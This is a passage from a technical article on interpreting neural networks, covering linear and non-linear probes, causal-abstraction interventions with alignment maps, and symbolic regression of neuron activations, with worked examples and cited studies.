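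The cancellation requires precise activations, because large weights of opposite sign also amplify noise. If each of the first two neurons has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best combination reaches 0.786 and the g³ neuron alone reaches 0.785, so the second neuron loses almost all of its advantage.

A linear probe can succeed on a wide layer after a bottleneck where it fails on the bottleneck itself, even though the wide layer has no additional information about the input. A ReLU neuron that receives f from the bottleneck outputs zero until f reaches a threshold, then rises linearly. The threshold can differ between neurons, so a weighted sum of them is a piecewise linear function of f, which can closely approximate the inverse of φ if there are enough neurons.

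The neurons don't even need training for this. Kutluozen and colleagues give a version of the classical theorem on random features that states how many are enough. A random feature is a function ψ(x; ω) of the input x whose parameters ω come from a random draw and stay fixed. The theorem applies to concepts that are weighted averages over all possible features:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

where β(ω) is the weight of the feature with parameters ω. If a layer contains d randomly drawn features, the average of β(ω)ψ(x; ω) over those d features estimates z(x), much as a poll of d people estimates the opinion of a population. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest value a feature can take and R (unrelated to R²) limits the typical size of the weights. For k concepts, a linear readout with a total squared error of at most ε exists with probability at least 1 − δ once

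d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ).

Halving the permitted error doubles the required width. A concept that changes abruptly with the input needs larger weights, and therefore many more features. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Finding them takes labelled examples, and a few hundred may well be too few for a probe with thousands of weights.

### Graded concepts in an audio model

Sound properties are a practical test because they are graded and have standard units. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) studied CLAP, a model that learns to match recordings with text descriptions and represents each recording by 512 numbers. On five data sets, from white noise to full songs, linear probes had an R² between 0.67 and 0.95 for reverberation time and between 0.76 and 0.99 for loudness. More flexible probes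 usually did slightly better.

The results for the spectral centroid, roughly the average frequency of a sound, varied far more. Martel and colleagues measured it in hertz and in semitones, a logarithmic scale. Each value in hertz corresponds to exactly one value in semitones, so the two scales carry the same information. In semitones, the linear probes had an R² between 0.36 and 0.97. In hertz, their R² was below zero on four of the five data sets, while non-linear probes predicted the centroid reasonably well on all five.

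Martel and colleagues take this as evidence that the centroid lies on a curved surface that no single direction can capture. Changing the units changes φ and so can change the score, but the logarithm is too close to linear over the range tested to explain such a large drop. In the white-noise data, the target frequencies were spread evenly between 500 and 5,000 hertz, and over that range the squared correlation between a frequency and its logarithm is 0.93. Since the semitone probe had an R² of 0.97, a well-fitted probe in hertz should have come close to 0.9.

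A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the average. This is suspicious, because a linear probe can guess the average by setting all its weights to zero. With 513 parameters and tens of thousands of examples, overfitting is a less likely cause than the fitting procedure. Martel and colleagues used a form of gradient descent that, at their settings, changes each weight by roughly 0.001 per step, instead of solving the least-squares equations directly.

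On the smallest data set, the probe took about 11,000 training steps, so no weight could have moved much farther than 11, while the targets ran into the thousands. The three worst failures were on the three smallest data sets, where the probe took the fewest steps. A network with two layers of weights can produce large outputs more easily because the weights in its layers multiply together. Solving for the probe's weights exactly, or rescaling the targets before training, would show whether this limit caused the failures.

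The semitone results are better evidence of real curvature. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised R² from 0.73 to 0.90 on single notes and from 0.36 to 0.64 on one of the music collections. The linear probe evidently could not recover some of the information, even from a layer of 512 numbers.

Probes can also fail because a model has lost information rather than distorted it. Three of the other audio models that Martel and colleagues tested adjust every recording to a standard volume, and no probe of any kind could read the loudness from them. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) describes a partial loss in DINOv3. Linear probes for physical quantities were less accurate on intense cases than on moderate ones, and two probes with more flexibility did not remove the decline, so the model probably doesn't distinguish well among intense cases.

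A monotone distortion is mainly a problem for graded concepts in a bottleneck, where the probe has only one distorted copy of the concept. If the encoding is not monotone, even a yes-or-no probe can fail, and extra neurons help only if they carry information the first one lacks. This problem can also occur in wide layers when a concept is stored as an angle or a magnitude. A linear probe will often succeed on an ordinary graded concept in a wide layer, but its success is weaker evidence about the representation than it seems.

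### Good scores from curved representations

With one neuron and one concept, a linear regression has the same R² whether it predicts the concept from the neuron or the neuron from the concept, because R² is the squared correlation between them in both cases. In a wide layer, the two directions can give very different results. Suppose that two neurons in a layer of 100 output two independent concepts exactly, and that the other 98 have the same variance but are unrelated to either concept. A linear probe predicts both concepts perfectly from the layer, but the concepts explain only 2% of the layer's variance.

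Kutluozen and colleagues use this asymmetry to ask what a successful probe has found. One possibility is what they call a linear world model, in which the activations are a straight-line function of the concepts plus a small remainder:

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x)

Here f(x) is the full list of activations, z(x) the list of concepts, W a matrix, μ a constant and ε(x) the remainder, which has little variance and no linear correlation with the concepts. The other possibility is a rich collection of non-linear features that a linear probe can combine to recover the concepts, as it could with random features. Either could produce a high probe score, so the paper proposes three further tests.

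Reverse predictivity is the share of the layer's variance that a linear regression from the concepts explains. In the example with 100 neurons, it is 0.02. A linear function of twelve concepts can vary in at most twelve directions, so it cannot explain more variance than the layer's first twelve principal components do. Dividing reverse predictivity by this upper limit makes different networks easier to compare.

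Spectral concentration tests whether the layer's main directions of variation are linear functions of the concepts. It is the average R² from linearly predicting each of the layer's top principal components, the directions of largest variance, from the concepts. The number of components equals the number of concepts, and the components are first rescaled to equal variance. The remaining test, out-of-distribution generalisation, measures how well a probe fitted under one condition works under another.

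Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests on their simulated networks, where the two concepts are the coordinates of a random point in a square. They passed the coordinates through 256 fixed cosine functions, and a linear function of the coordinates explained only about a quarter of the variance in the resulting values. A small ReLU network then processed these values. The researchers left some networks at their random initial weights and trained others, with or without weight decay, to output the coordinates through a linear readout.

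The linear probe gave these networks almost the same scores. Its R² was nearly perfect for untrained networks with about 100 neurons, and 1.000 for both kinds of trained network at 1,024 neurons. At that larger width, the reverse R² was 0.9935 for the network trained with weight decay, 0.7841 for the one trained without it, and only about 0.2 for the untrained network. The network with weight decay mapped the square of coordinates to a flat sheet in activation space, while the untrained network mapped it to a saddle that curved in directions the probe did not use.

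Weight decay probably has this effect because it penalizes large weights, and a readout needs large weights to read a coordinate from a direction with little variance. When the coordinates account for most of the variance, the readout can use smaller weights.

The other two tests were less reliable in wide networks. Spectral concentration in untrained networks rose from 0.16 at 4 neurons to 0.71 at 1,024, and at the largest widths, probes on untrained networks generalised almost as well as probes on trained ones. Reverse predictivity distinguished trained from untrained networks at every width, which makes it the most convincing of the three tests in this simulation.

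The experiment on real vision models used 10,000 cartoon scenes, each drawn in two styles, underwater and Wild West. The concepts were twelve coordinates giving the positions of four people and two animals. The table shows the results, averaged over the two styles, for a medium-sized DINOv3 model with 768 numbers per image and for the same architecture with random weights.

| Test | Pretrained | Untrained |
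|---|---|---|
| R² of the linear probe | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when the probe changes style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

An untrained network reaches most of the pretrained network's score on the linear probe. The relative gap is much larger on the other tests, so pretraining clearly does more than supply a rich set of features. But the pretrained model is far from a linear world model, since the positions explain less than 20% of its variance. This is hardly a defect, because a general-purpose vision model has many other things to represent. Among three DINOv3 models, the largest had a higher probe score than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26).

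Two control experiments make the probe scores even less impressive. A linear probe on an untrained ResNet-50, an older vision network, had an R² of 0.95, slightly above the 0.93 for the pretrained version. A linear probe on the raw pixels of shrunken images reached 0.995, higher than on any of the networks. Each person or animal moved only within its own lane, so each pixel in that lane responded to a different part of the object's range. The pixels therefore acted like many neurons that each distort the position differently, and a weighted sum of them could recover it.

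The pattern held for all six pretrained vision transformers in the study, including three from the DINOv3 family. Each of the six had a reverse R² 0.145 to 0.235 higher than its untrained counterpart. The pattern also held for photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as hair colour. On these photographs, DINOv3 and CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained networks.

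Results on simpler images were less consistent. On a data set of single plain shapes, DINOv3 had a better probe score than its untrained version (0.42 against 0.16) but a much lower reverse R² (0.09 against 0.61). The untrained network's output varied almost entirely along one or two directions, and much of that variation followed simple properties of the image. A high reverse R² therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything either. In two of six comparisons on such data sets, changing the numerical coding of the same concepts also changed which network had the higher reverse R².

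The tests also share the linear probe's main weakness, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. A layer that encodes a concept faithfully along a curve scores low on them, just like a layer that barely represents the concept. For the single neuron that outputs g²¹, reverse predictivity and spectral concentration are both 0.24, the same as the probe's R², even though the neuron encodes only g.

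## What non-linear probes gain and what they cost

The obvious fix for a curved distortion is a non-linear probe, which can learn φ⁻¹. This works well for a single neuron and has little downside. In a wide layer, however, a probe flexible enough to undo the distortion may also be flexible enough to compute the concept itself, in which case its success doesn't show that the layer encodes the concept.

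### Undoing the distortion of one neuron

A continuous, invertible φ on an interval either always rises or always falls, so a probe restricted to monotone functions is enough. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function u that minimises the average of (g − u(f))², where f is the neuron's output and g is the concept's value. It sorts the examples by f and lists their concept values in that order. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, it groups the two and replaces both with the group's average. It keeps merging groups this way until no value is lower than the one before it. For example, the values 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.3, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.9. If φ falls, the same procedure works on −f.

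The neuron that outputs g³ preserves the order of the concept values, so with enough examples, isotonic regression recovers g almost exactly and raises R² from the linear probe's 0.84 to nearly 1. For the neuron that outputs g², with g spread evenly between −1 and 1, R² stays at 0 whatever function we fit, because squaring removes the sign of g.

Like a linear probe, isotonic regression needs a candidate concept with known values and doesn't produce a formula for calculating the concept from the input. It produces only a curve relating the neuron's output to the concept.

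### Reading a concept or computing it

Isotonic regression has to sort the activations, which is impossible for a whole layer, so researchers usually fit a small neural network there.

Suppose a layer copies the four entries of a 2×2 matrix, and the entries are independent and normally distributed around zero. The determinant is uncorrelated with each entry, so a linear probe's R² is 0. But a probe that can multiply activations can calculate A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ and predict the determinant perfectly, although the network has not computed anything. The table gives R² with unlimited data for this layer and for a neuron that outputs g³, where g is again spread evenly between −1 and 1.

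| Probe | Determinant, from copies of the four entries | g, from a neuron that outputs g³ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.84 |
| Polynomial of degree two | 1 | 0.84 |
| Polynomial of degree three | 1 | 0.92 |
| Monotone function of one neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Any function | 1 | 1 |

The degree-two probe scores higher on the layer that has not computed its concept. The monotone fit gets both cases right because it takes only one number at a time as input. Any continuous function that maps four independent matrix entries to one number gives some different matrices the same output, so a flexible probe can compute little from a one-neuron bottleneck.

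A flexible probe on a wide layer may do all the work of computing the concept itself. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations determine the input, and a sufficiently flexible probe can compute any function of the input from them. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A layer can't have more mutual information with a concept than the input has, and a layer that keeps all inputs apart has exactly as much. If a layer keeps all inputs apart both before and after training, it therefore contains the same amount of information about the determinant at both points. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) treats probing as an estimate of mutual information, and on that view there is no reason to prefer a simple probe to a more accurate one.

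### Control tasks and usable information

Researchers who probe for linguistic properties also worried that a flexible probe might memorise its training labels. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a part-of-speech probe could learn that "walk" is usually a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to check for this. A control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which labels the word wherever it appears, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict these tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, so a probe that scores well by memorising has low selectivity.

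Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes and bilinear ones, which use products of activations, were more selective than small neural networks when predicting parts of speech, with similar accuracy. The networks were more accurate at predicting which words depend on each other grammatically. Changing the networks' design could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to regularize them, often didn't help.

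Selectivity is hard to interpret, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that was 74.48% accurate on random tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. When activations clearly identify each word, it is easy to look up that word's random tag, so accuracy on random tags also depends on the representation.

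Pimentel and colleagues objected that a control task is not much like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. They proposed instead comparing the activations with a simplified version, such as one that keeps the word but drops its context. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer when the probe has to memorise, even if its final accuracy is high.

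Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning would lead to success when patched into the model. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher AUROC than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

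None of this detects a probe that computes the concept itself. If we shuffle the determinants among the matrices in the copying layer, no probe can predict the shuffled values for new matrices. The degree-two probe therefore has the highest possible selectivity, even though it computes the determinant itself. Running the same probe on the raw input would reveal this, because it would score just as high.

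Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the choice of probe part of the definition of information. For a family F of allowed predictors, the usable information about g in the activations h is

I_F(h → g) = H_F(g) − H_F(g | h)

where H_F(g | h) is the smallest average log loss that a predictor in F can achieve when it sees h, and H_F(g) is the smallest it can achieve without h. Suppose F contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors. Usable information is then ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)), or about 1.3 bits for the g³ neuron. If F also allows monotone functions, it has no upper limit, because g can be recovered with any desired precision.

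Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from one layer to the next. A layer that turns the four matrix entries into their determinant raises the linearly usable information from zero, which matches the intuition that the network has computed something. But the definition doesn't specify which family to use.

### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor derive the family of probes from a symmetry. If two networks have linear readouts and give the same scores for every input, then under mild conditions their last-layer activations differ only by an affine map, h′ = Ah + b with A invertible, much as in the identifiability result for discriminative models. If a probe p can read a property from one network's activations, an equivalent probe should exist for the other. So whenever the family contains p(h), it should also contain p(Ah + b).

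They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the continuous probe families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree-one case.

For example, with a single activation z, replacing z by az + b in z² gives the sum of a multiple of z², a multiple of z and a constant, so quadratics remain quadratics. But shifting z in a ReLU, max(0, z − t), changes its threshold t. ReLUs with different thresholds are not weighted sums of one another, so no finite list of functions can produce all of them as weighted sums.

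Only the second requirement, that the sum of two probes in the class must also be in the class, rules out small neural network probes. A network probe with ten hidden neurons is stable under affine maps, because its first layer can absorb them, but the sum of two such probes generally needs twenty hidden neurons. The low-rank probes in Lee and Kondor's experiments, which add up a few products of linear functions, are also stable under affine maps and fail only the second requirement. So the theorem gives a principled reason to use polynomials, but it doesn't show that the scores of small network probes are an artefact of the coordinates.

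In one experiment, yes and no labels alternated around a circle, with N regions of each. A polynomial of degree d can change sign at most 2d times around a circle, so this task needs degree N. For every N from 2 to 8, polynomials of degree N − 1 scored at chance, and those of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995. In another experiment, Lee and Kondor applied 20 random affine maps to artificial activations. They could convert a full quadratic probe to the new coordinates with errors of about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to 50 chosen terms fell to an R² of −18.3, because the terms a probe needs depend on the coordinate system.

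The main test on language models was to predict whether a subject and a verb agree in number. Lee and Kondor trained linear probes on each word, then predicted agreement from the probes' 60 scores. Across three sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models, a linear combination of the scores had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a probe built around one product of linear functions reached 0.90 to 0.96. Full quadratic probes reached 0.82 to 0.87 but were nearly perfect on their training data, so their extra flexibility led to overfitting.

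This result also illustrates the drawback of non-linear probes. Lee and Kondor paired subjects and verbs from different sentences, so the model never processed the two words together and could not have computed whether they agreed. The probe computed agreement itself by comparing the grammatical number that the model had encoded for each word.

The symmetry also applies only to the last layer. A neuron in an earlier layer can have any invertible φ, and changing φ changes which functions of g a polynomial of fixed degree can express. For example, recovering g from g³ requires a cube root, which is not a polynomial. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have different symmetries, which could justify richer probes. For a single distorted neuron, the monotone functions are the family that stays the same under every invertible φ.

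### Interventions face the same problem

A probe can show at most that information is available. To find out whether a network uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input but replace some activations with those from a source input. If the network follows a certain algorithm, its output should match what the algorithm returns on the base input when the corresponding variable is set to the value it has on the source input. The share of cases in which the outputs match is the interchange-intervention accuracy. An algorithm that matches the network under all such interventions is a causal abstraction of it.

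A distortion doesn't affect this test for a bottleneck neuron. If f = φ(g), replacing the neuron's output with its output for the source also replaces the value of g. The later layers receive exactly the number they would normally receive for that value, whatever the shape of φ.

In a wide layer, the concept may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, an invertible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates, then apply the inverse map to return to activations. They usually use rotations as maps, assuming that the concept lies along directions in activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without this assumption.

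The layer that copies four matrix entries makes the problem concrete. Suppose that later layers compute the determinant g from the copies and output it. The map

(A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁, A₂₂) → (g, A₁₁, A₁₂, A₂₁)

is invertible as long as A₁₁ isn't zero, since A₂₂ = (g + A₁₂A₂₁)/A₁₁. Let the base matrix have the rows (1, 0) and (5, 1), with determinant 1, and let the source have determinant 2. Swapping the first coordinate and mapping back changes the base matrix to (1, 0) and (5, 2). The network then outputs 2, just as it would if the copying layer stored the determinant. The intervention succeeds every time, but only because the alignment map computes the determinant and adjusts A₂₂ to match.

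Sutter and colleagues prove a far more general result. With unrestricted alignment maps, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under the following assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as with texts and digital images. Different inputs must have different activations in every layer, and every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer.

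The alignment map in the proof works roughly like a lookup table. Because the activations identify the input, the map can store each variable's value in its own coordinate and record everything else in the unused ones. After a swap, the inverse map sends the new combination to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The paper calls this a form of extreme overfitting. It proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

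The experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. In the first task, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to take four lists of numbers and decide whether the first two and the last two were either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. The network reached over 99% accuracy, and they compared it with an algorithm that first checks each pair for equality. With linear maps, the interchange-intervention accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer stored the two checks separately there. With non-linear maps, made from invertible neural networks, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% even on networks with random weights.

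The maps failed on one algorithm, which copies the first list and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, so maps of realistic size evidently can't fit every algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, and the researchers attribute the failure to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

The second task used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A text introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, the order in which the names appear. Only models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet non-linear maps achieved perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map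 was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

The learned maps had low accuracy when the test texts used different names from the training texts, so they depended on the names in the training texts. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers may miss concepts the network encodes non-linearly if they restrict the maps to linear ones, but can't learn much about the network from high accuracy without that restriction. A later paper, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), still lists this dilemma as unresolved.

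*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also mislead. For example, a language model might have a neuron *a* that records whether a sentence's subject is a man (−1) or a woman (+1) but has no effect on anything. Another direction, *s*, makes the next verb plural when it is positive, and is −0.5 for a singular subject. A rotation can combine the two into the coordinate (*a* + *s*)/√2. If we copy this coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, both *a* and *s* rise by 1. This raises *s* to 0.5 and makes the verb plural, as though the model used gender to choose between "is" and "are".

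The paper found such a feature in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. It also examined a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. The maps could control this step, but removing the two dimensions they found reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore seems to add without the supposed carry feature, although language models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

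### What would count as proof

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but do not treat it as a refutation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any alignment map, because the map lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. However, they think such a claim may lack explanatory value.

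A circuit might compute whether the first pair of objects is equal and, separately, the final answer, but never compute whether the second pair is equal. We can still work that out from the other two values. With a suitable map, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. But we might not want to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the second pair is equal.

Geiger and colleagues expect an explanation to predict behaviour in new situations. If a child compares shapes and faces by checking each pair, the child should also succeed with arrows. They also adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. If a network treats two different faces as equal and then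 gives the wrong answer, the error is evidence of what the network represents.

By Lee and Kondor's standard, a successful low-degree probe shows that a property is easy to extract in any affine coordinate system, whether or not the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues offer no general standard for deciding whether a network uses a property. They recommend linear maps if there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise comparing how accuracy rises as the map becomes more complex. *Parasite Features* treats success under intervention as necessary but not sufficient to show use, even for linear maps.

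Testing a map on new inputs is a good way to detect memorising, as it did for the maps that failed on new names. It is less useful for detecting a map that computes the concept itself. The determinant map for the copying layer works for every matrix with a non-zero A₁₁, including ones nobody has tried. To reject it, we have to object to the map itself, for example because it contains the whole formula for the determinant. That means deciding how much of the computation a map may do, which we can't determine from probe scores or intervention accuracy.

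We can largely avoid this judgement with a one-neuron bottleneck, because we can test both halves of Wetzel's definition by fitting one monotone function in each direction and checking its predictions on held-out data.

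## Why direct symbolic regression recovers the wrong formula

Direct symbolic regression fits a formula to the neuron's output, φ(g(x)), so the formula must describe both φ and the concept g to have a small error. The search may therefore return a formula that fits very well but doesn't contain g, even when the neuron encodes only that concept.

### How the search scores a formula

The usual measure of a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree, where every operation, variable and constant counts as one node. The formula x·x + v·v has four variables, two multiplications and one addition, for a total of 7 nodes. The determinant of a 2×2 matrix also has 7.

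According to *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), PySR's genetic algorithm keeps several separate populations of formulas. In each population, it repeatedly draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and picks the fittest with a fixed probability. Fitness combines accuracy and simplicity. The algorithm then randomly changes a copy of the chosen formula and keeps the changed copy with a probability that depends on its fitness. After a round of these selections and changes, it may simplify formulas and adjust their constants to fit the data better, and it sometimes moves formulas between populations.

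The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − h(x))² for a neuron f and a candidate formula h. To recommend one formula from the Pareto front, PySR calculates how much each formula improves on the previous one per additional node:

score = (log E_previous − log E) / (c − c_previous)

where E is the error and c the number of nodes. Tan and colleagues print the front for a neuron in a network trained on particles that attract each other. Here m is the mass of the attracting particle, Δx and Δy are the distances along each axis, and r is the total distance. The table leaves out constant factors and offsets.

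| Nodes | Error | Main part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0888 | a constant |
| 9 | 0.0877 | m(Δx + Δy) |
| 12 | 0.0687 | Δx/r³ |
| 14 | 0.0513 | mΔx/r³ |
| 16 | 0.0260 | m(Δx + Δy)/r³ |
| 18 | 0.0128 | m(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ |
| 20 | 0.0125 | the same, with 0.06 added to m |

PySR recommended the 18-node formula, which has the correct form. But the error fell by only about 1% between the 1-node and 9-node formulas. A genetic search improves partial formulas, so it gets little guidance while they are hardly better than a constant.

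### What a distortion adds

Suppose a neuron encodes g = x·x + v·v, twice the energy of a ball on a spring in suitable units, and outputs tanh(g/2). If tanh is not among the building blocks, the search can write the output as 1 − 2/(exp(g) + 1). This formula takes 14 nodes, 7 for the concept g and 7 for the distortion. The next table compares it with others for data in which g is spread evenly between 0 and 4.

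| Formula | Nodes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 1 | 0 |
| g | 7 | −32 |
| 0.20 + 0.23g | 11 | 0.91 |
| 1 − exp(−0.69g) | 12 | 0.99 |
| 1 − 2/(exp(g) + 1) | 14 | 1 |
| best quadratic in g | 21 | 0.999 |

The concept g by itself fits the neuron's output very poorly, because the output stays below 1 while g goes up to 4. Its formula has more nodes than a constant and a larger error, so it cannot appear on the Pareto front. The search would probably still succeed here, because the distortion has a short formula and all the good formulas in the table contain x·x + v·v, which a physicist would recognise.

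A learned distortion usually has no short formula. It combines the effects of all the weights before the neuron, so writing it out exactly could take as many terms as the network has weights. The search can only approximate it, for example with a polynomial, and a closer approximation needs more nodes. A polynomial of degree d in g has 10d + 1 nodes, because g appears d times and takes 7 nodes each time. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues limited formulas to a complexity of 25, which would allow a quadratic in this g but not a cubic.

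When a formula can have only a few nodes, the one that fits the neuron best may describe the distortion well and the concept badly. Suppose the concept is g = x + 0.1v, where x and v are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The neuron outputs g³, and the building blocks are addition, multiplication and constants.

| Formula | Nodes | R² |
|---|---|---|
| x·x·x | 5 | 0.96 |
| 0.61·(x + 0.1·v) | 7 | 0.83 |
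| x·x·(x + 0.3·v) | 9 | 0.9996 |
| (x + 0.1·v)·(x + 0.1·v)·(x + 0.1·v) | 17 | 1 |

The shortest formula doesn't include v, yet it fits better than the correct concept with a linear φ. The 9-node formula fits almost perfectly, but it isn't a function of g. When x is 0, it returns 0 for every v, while the concept equals 0.1v. A researcher who took the bracketed expression as the concept would give v three times its true weight, and would have little reason to suspect the error with an R² of 0.9996.

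The exact formula needs 8 more nodes to explain the last 0.04% of the variance. If the neuron's output scatters around g³ by more than that, the exact formula has almost no advantage in accuracy. In this example, a power operator would solve the problem by reducing the exact formula to 7 nodes, but no ready-made operator exists for a distortion that a network has learned.

### The size of the search

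Longer formulas are also harder to find. The four arithmetic operations, the exponential function, the variables x and v, and a constant can form 39,423 expression trees with 7 nodes and about 25.5 billion with 14. Many of these trees are equivalent, and a genetic search doesn't try them all, but their number grows roughly sevenfold with each added node.

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer et al., 2020) gives a similar calculation for nested functions. If the inner and outer functions each have a billion candidates, searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, but only two billion candidates if the functions can be fitted separately. Direct symbolic regression on a neuron cannot fit them separately, because the data contain x and φ(g(x)) but not g(x).

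Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, prove that no algorithm can find the best formula in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They start from the problem of deciding whether multiples of given whole numbers can add up to a target, which is already known to be hard. For 6, 9 and 20, the target 44 is possible (four sixes and a twenty), but 43 is not. This becomes a symbolic regression problem with a single data point, x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9, x₃ = 20 and y = 43, and addition as the only allowed operation. A formula with zero error exists exactly when the multiples can reach the target.

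The result also holds if formulas can include arbitrary constants, because a second data point, with all inputs and the output equal to zero, forces the added constant to be zero. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) calls this proof limited and gives another, which represents the space of formulas as a graph.

We can infer little about a particular neuron from worst-case hardness. The difficult cases in Virgolin and Pissis's proof have one or two data points and no distortion, and many real formulas are easy to find. But because the worst case is hard, existing programs either cannot guarantee finding the best formula or search only a small part of the space, so a failed search is weak evidence that the neuron encodes nothing readable.

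### Why summed forces are easier to recover

Direct symbolic regression has worked on hidden neurons, most clearly in networks whose design keeps φ close to a straight line. Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of particles. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a second part uses the sum to predict the particle's acceleration. The training data contain accelerations but no individual forces.

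Adding the messages together rules out most distortions. Suppose forces act along a line and each message is the cube of a force. Two forces of 1 give a total message of 2, and so does a single force of 1.26. The net forces are 2 and 1.26, but the second part of the network receives the same number in both cases, so it can't give the correct acceleration for both.

More generally, let F be the function that the second part computes for a given particle. If we ignore the particle's mass and the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours, then two messages e₁ and e₂ must satisfy

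F(e₁ + e₂) = F(e₁) + F(e₂)

because the net force is the sum of the individual forces. A continuous function with this property is linear. If a message has as many components as the force, F is also invertible, so each message is a linear function of the force. Cranmer and colleagues call this a rough explanation, since no trained network is perfect. If the number of neighbours is fixed, as in any one of their simulations, the messages can also contain a constant offset, which the second part can subtract.

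They tested the prediction by fitting the most variable message components as linear combinations of the true force components. When the number of message components matched the number of spatial dimensions (two or three), R² was between 0.947 and 1.000 across the eight reported simulations. With 100 components and no further restriction, R² never exceeded 0.036. Both designs predicted accelerations about equally well, with average errors of 0.046 and 0.047 on springs in two dimensions, for example.

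The larger messages may still contain the force despite this low R². Their extra components can carry other quantities, as long as the second part of the network doesn't use them. The fit predicts the message from the force, the same direction as reverse predictivity, so a linear probe for the force could still succeed. But a symbolic search on one component would also have to describe whatever else that component contains.

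Penalizing the size of the messages, which pushes unnecessary components towards zero, raised R² to at least 0.977 for three of the four force laws. For electric charges, it left R² at 0.004 and 0.002, although the network again predicted about as well as the other designs.

Cranmer and colleagues then ran a program called Eureqa on 5,000 examples of a message component, using the mean absolute error instead of the squared error. They made the search easier by supplying Δx, Δy and r instead of raw positions. For springs in two dimensions, it returned

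0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(r − 1)/r, a weighted sum of the two components of a spring force.

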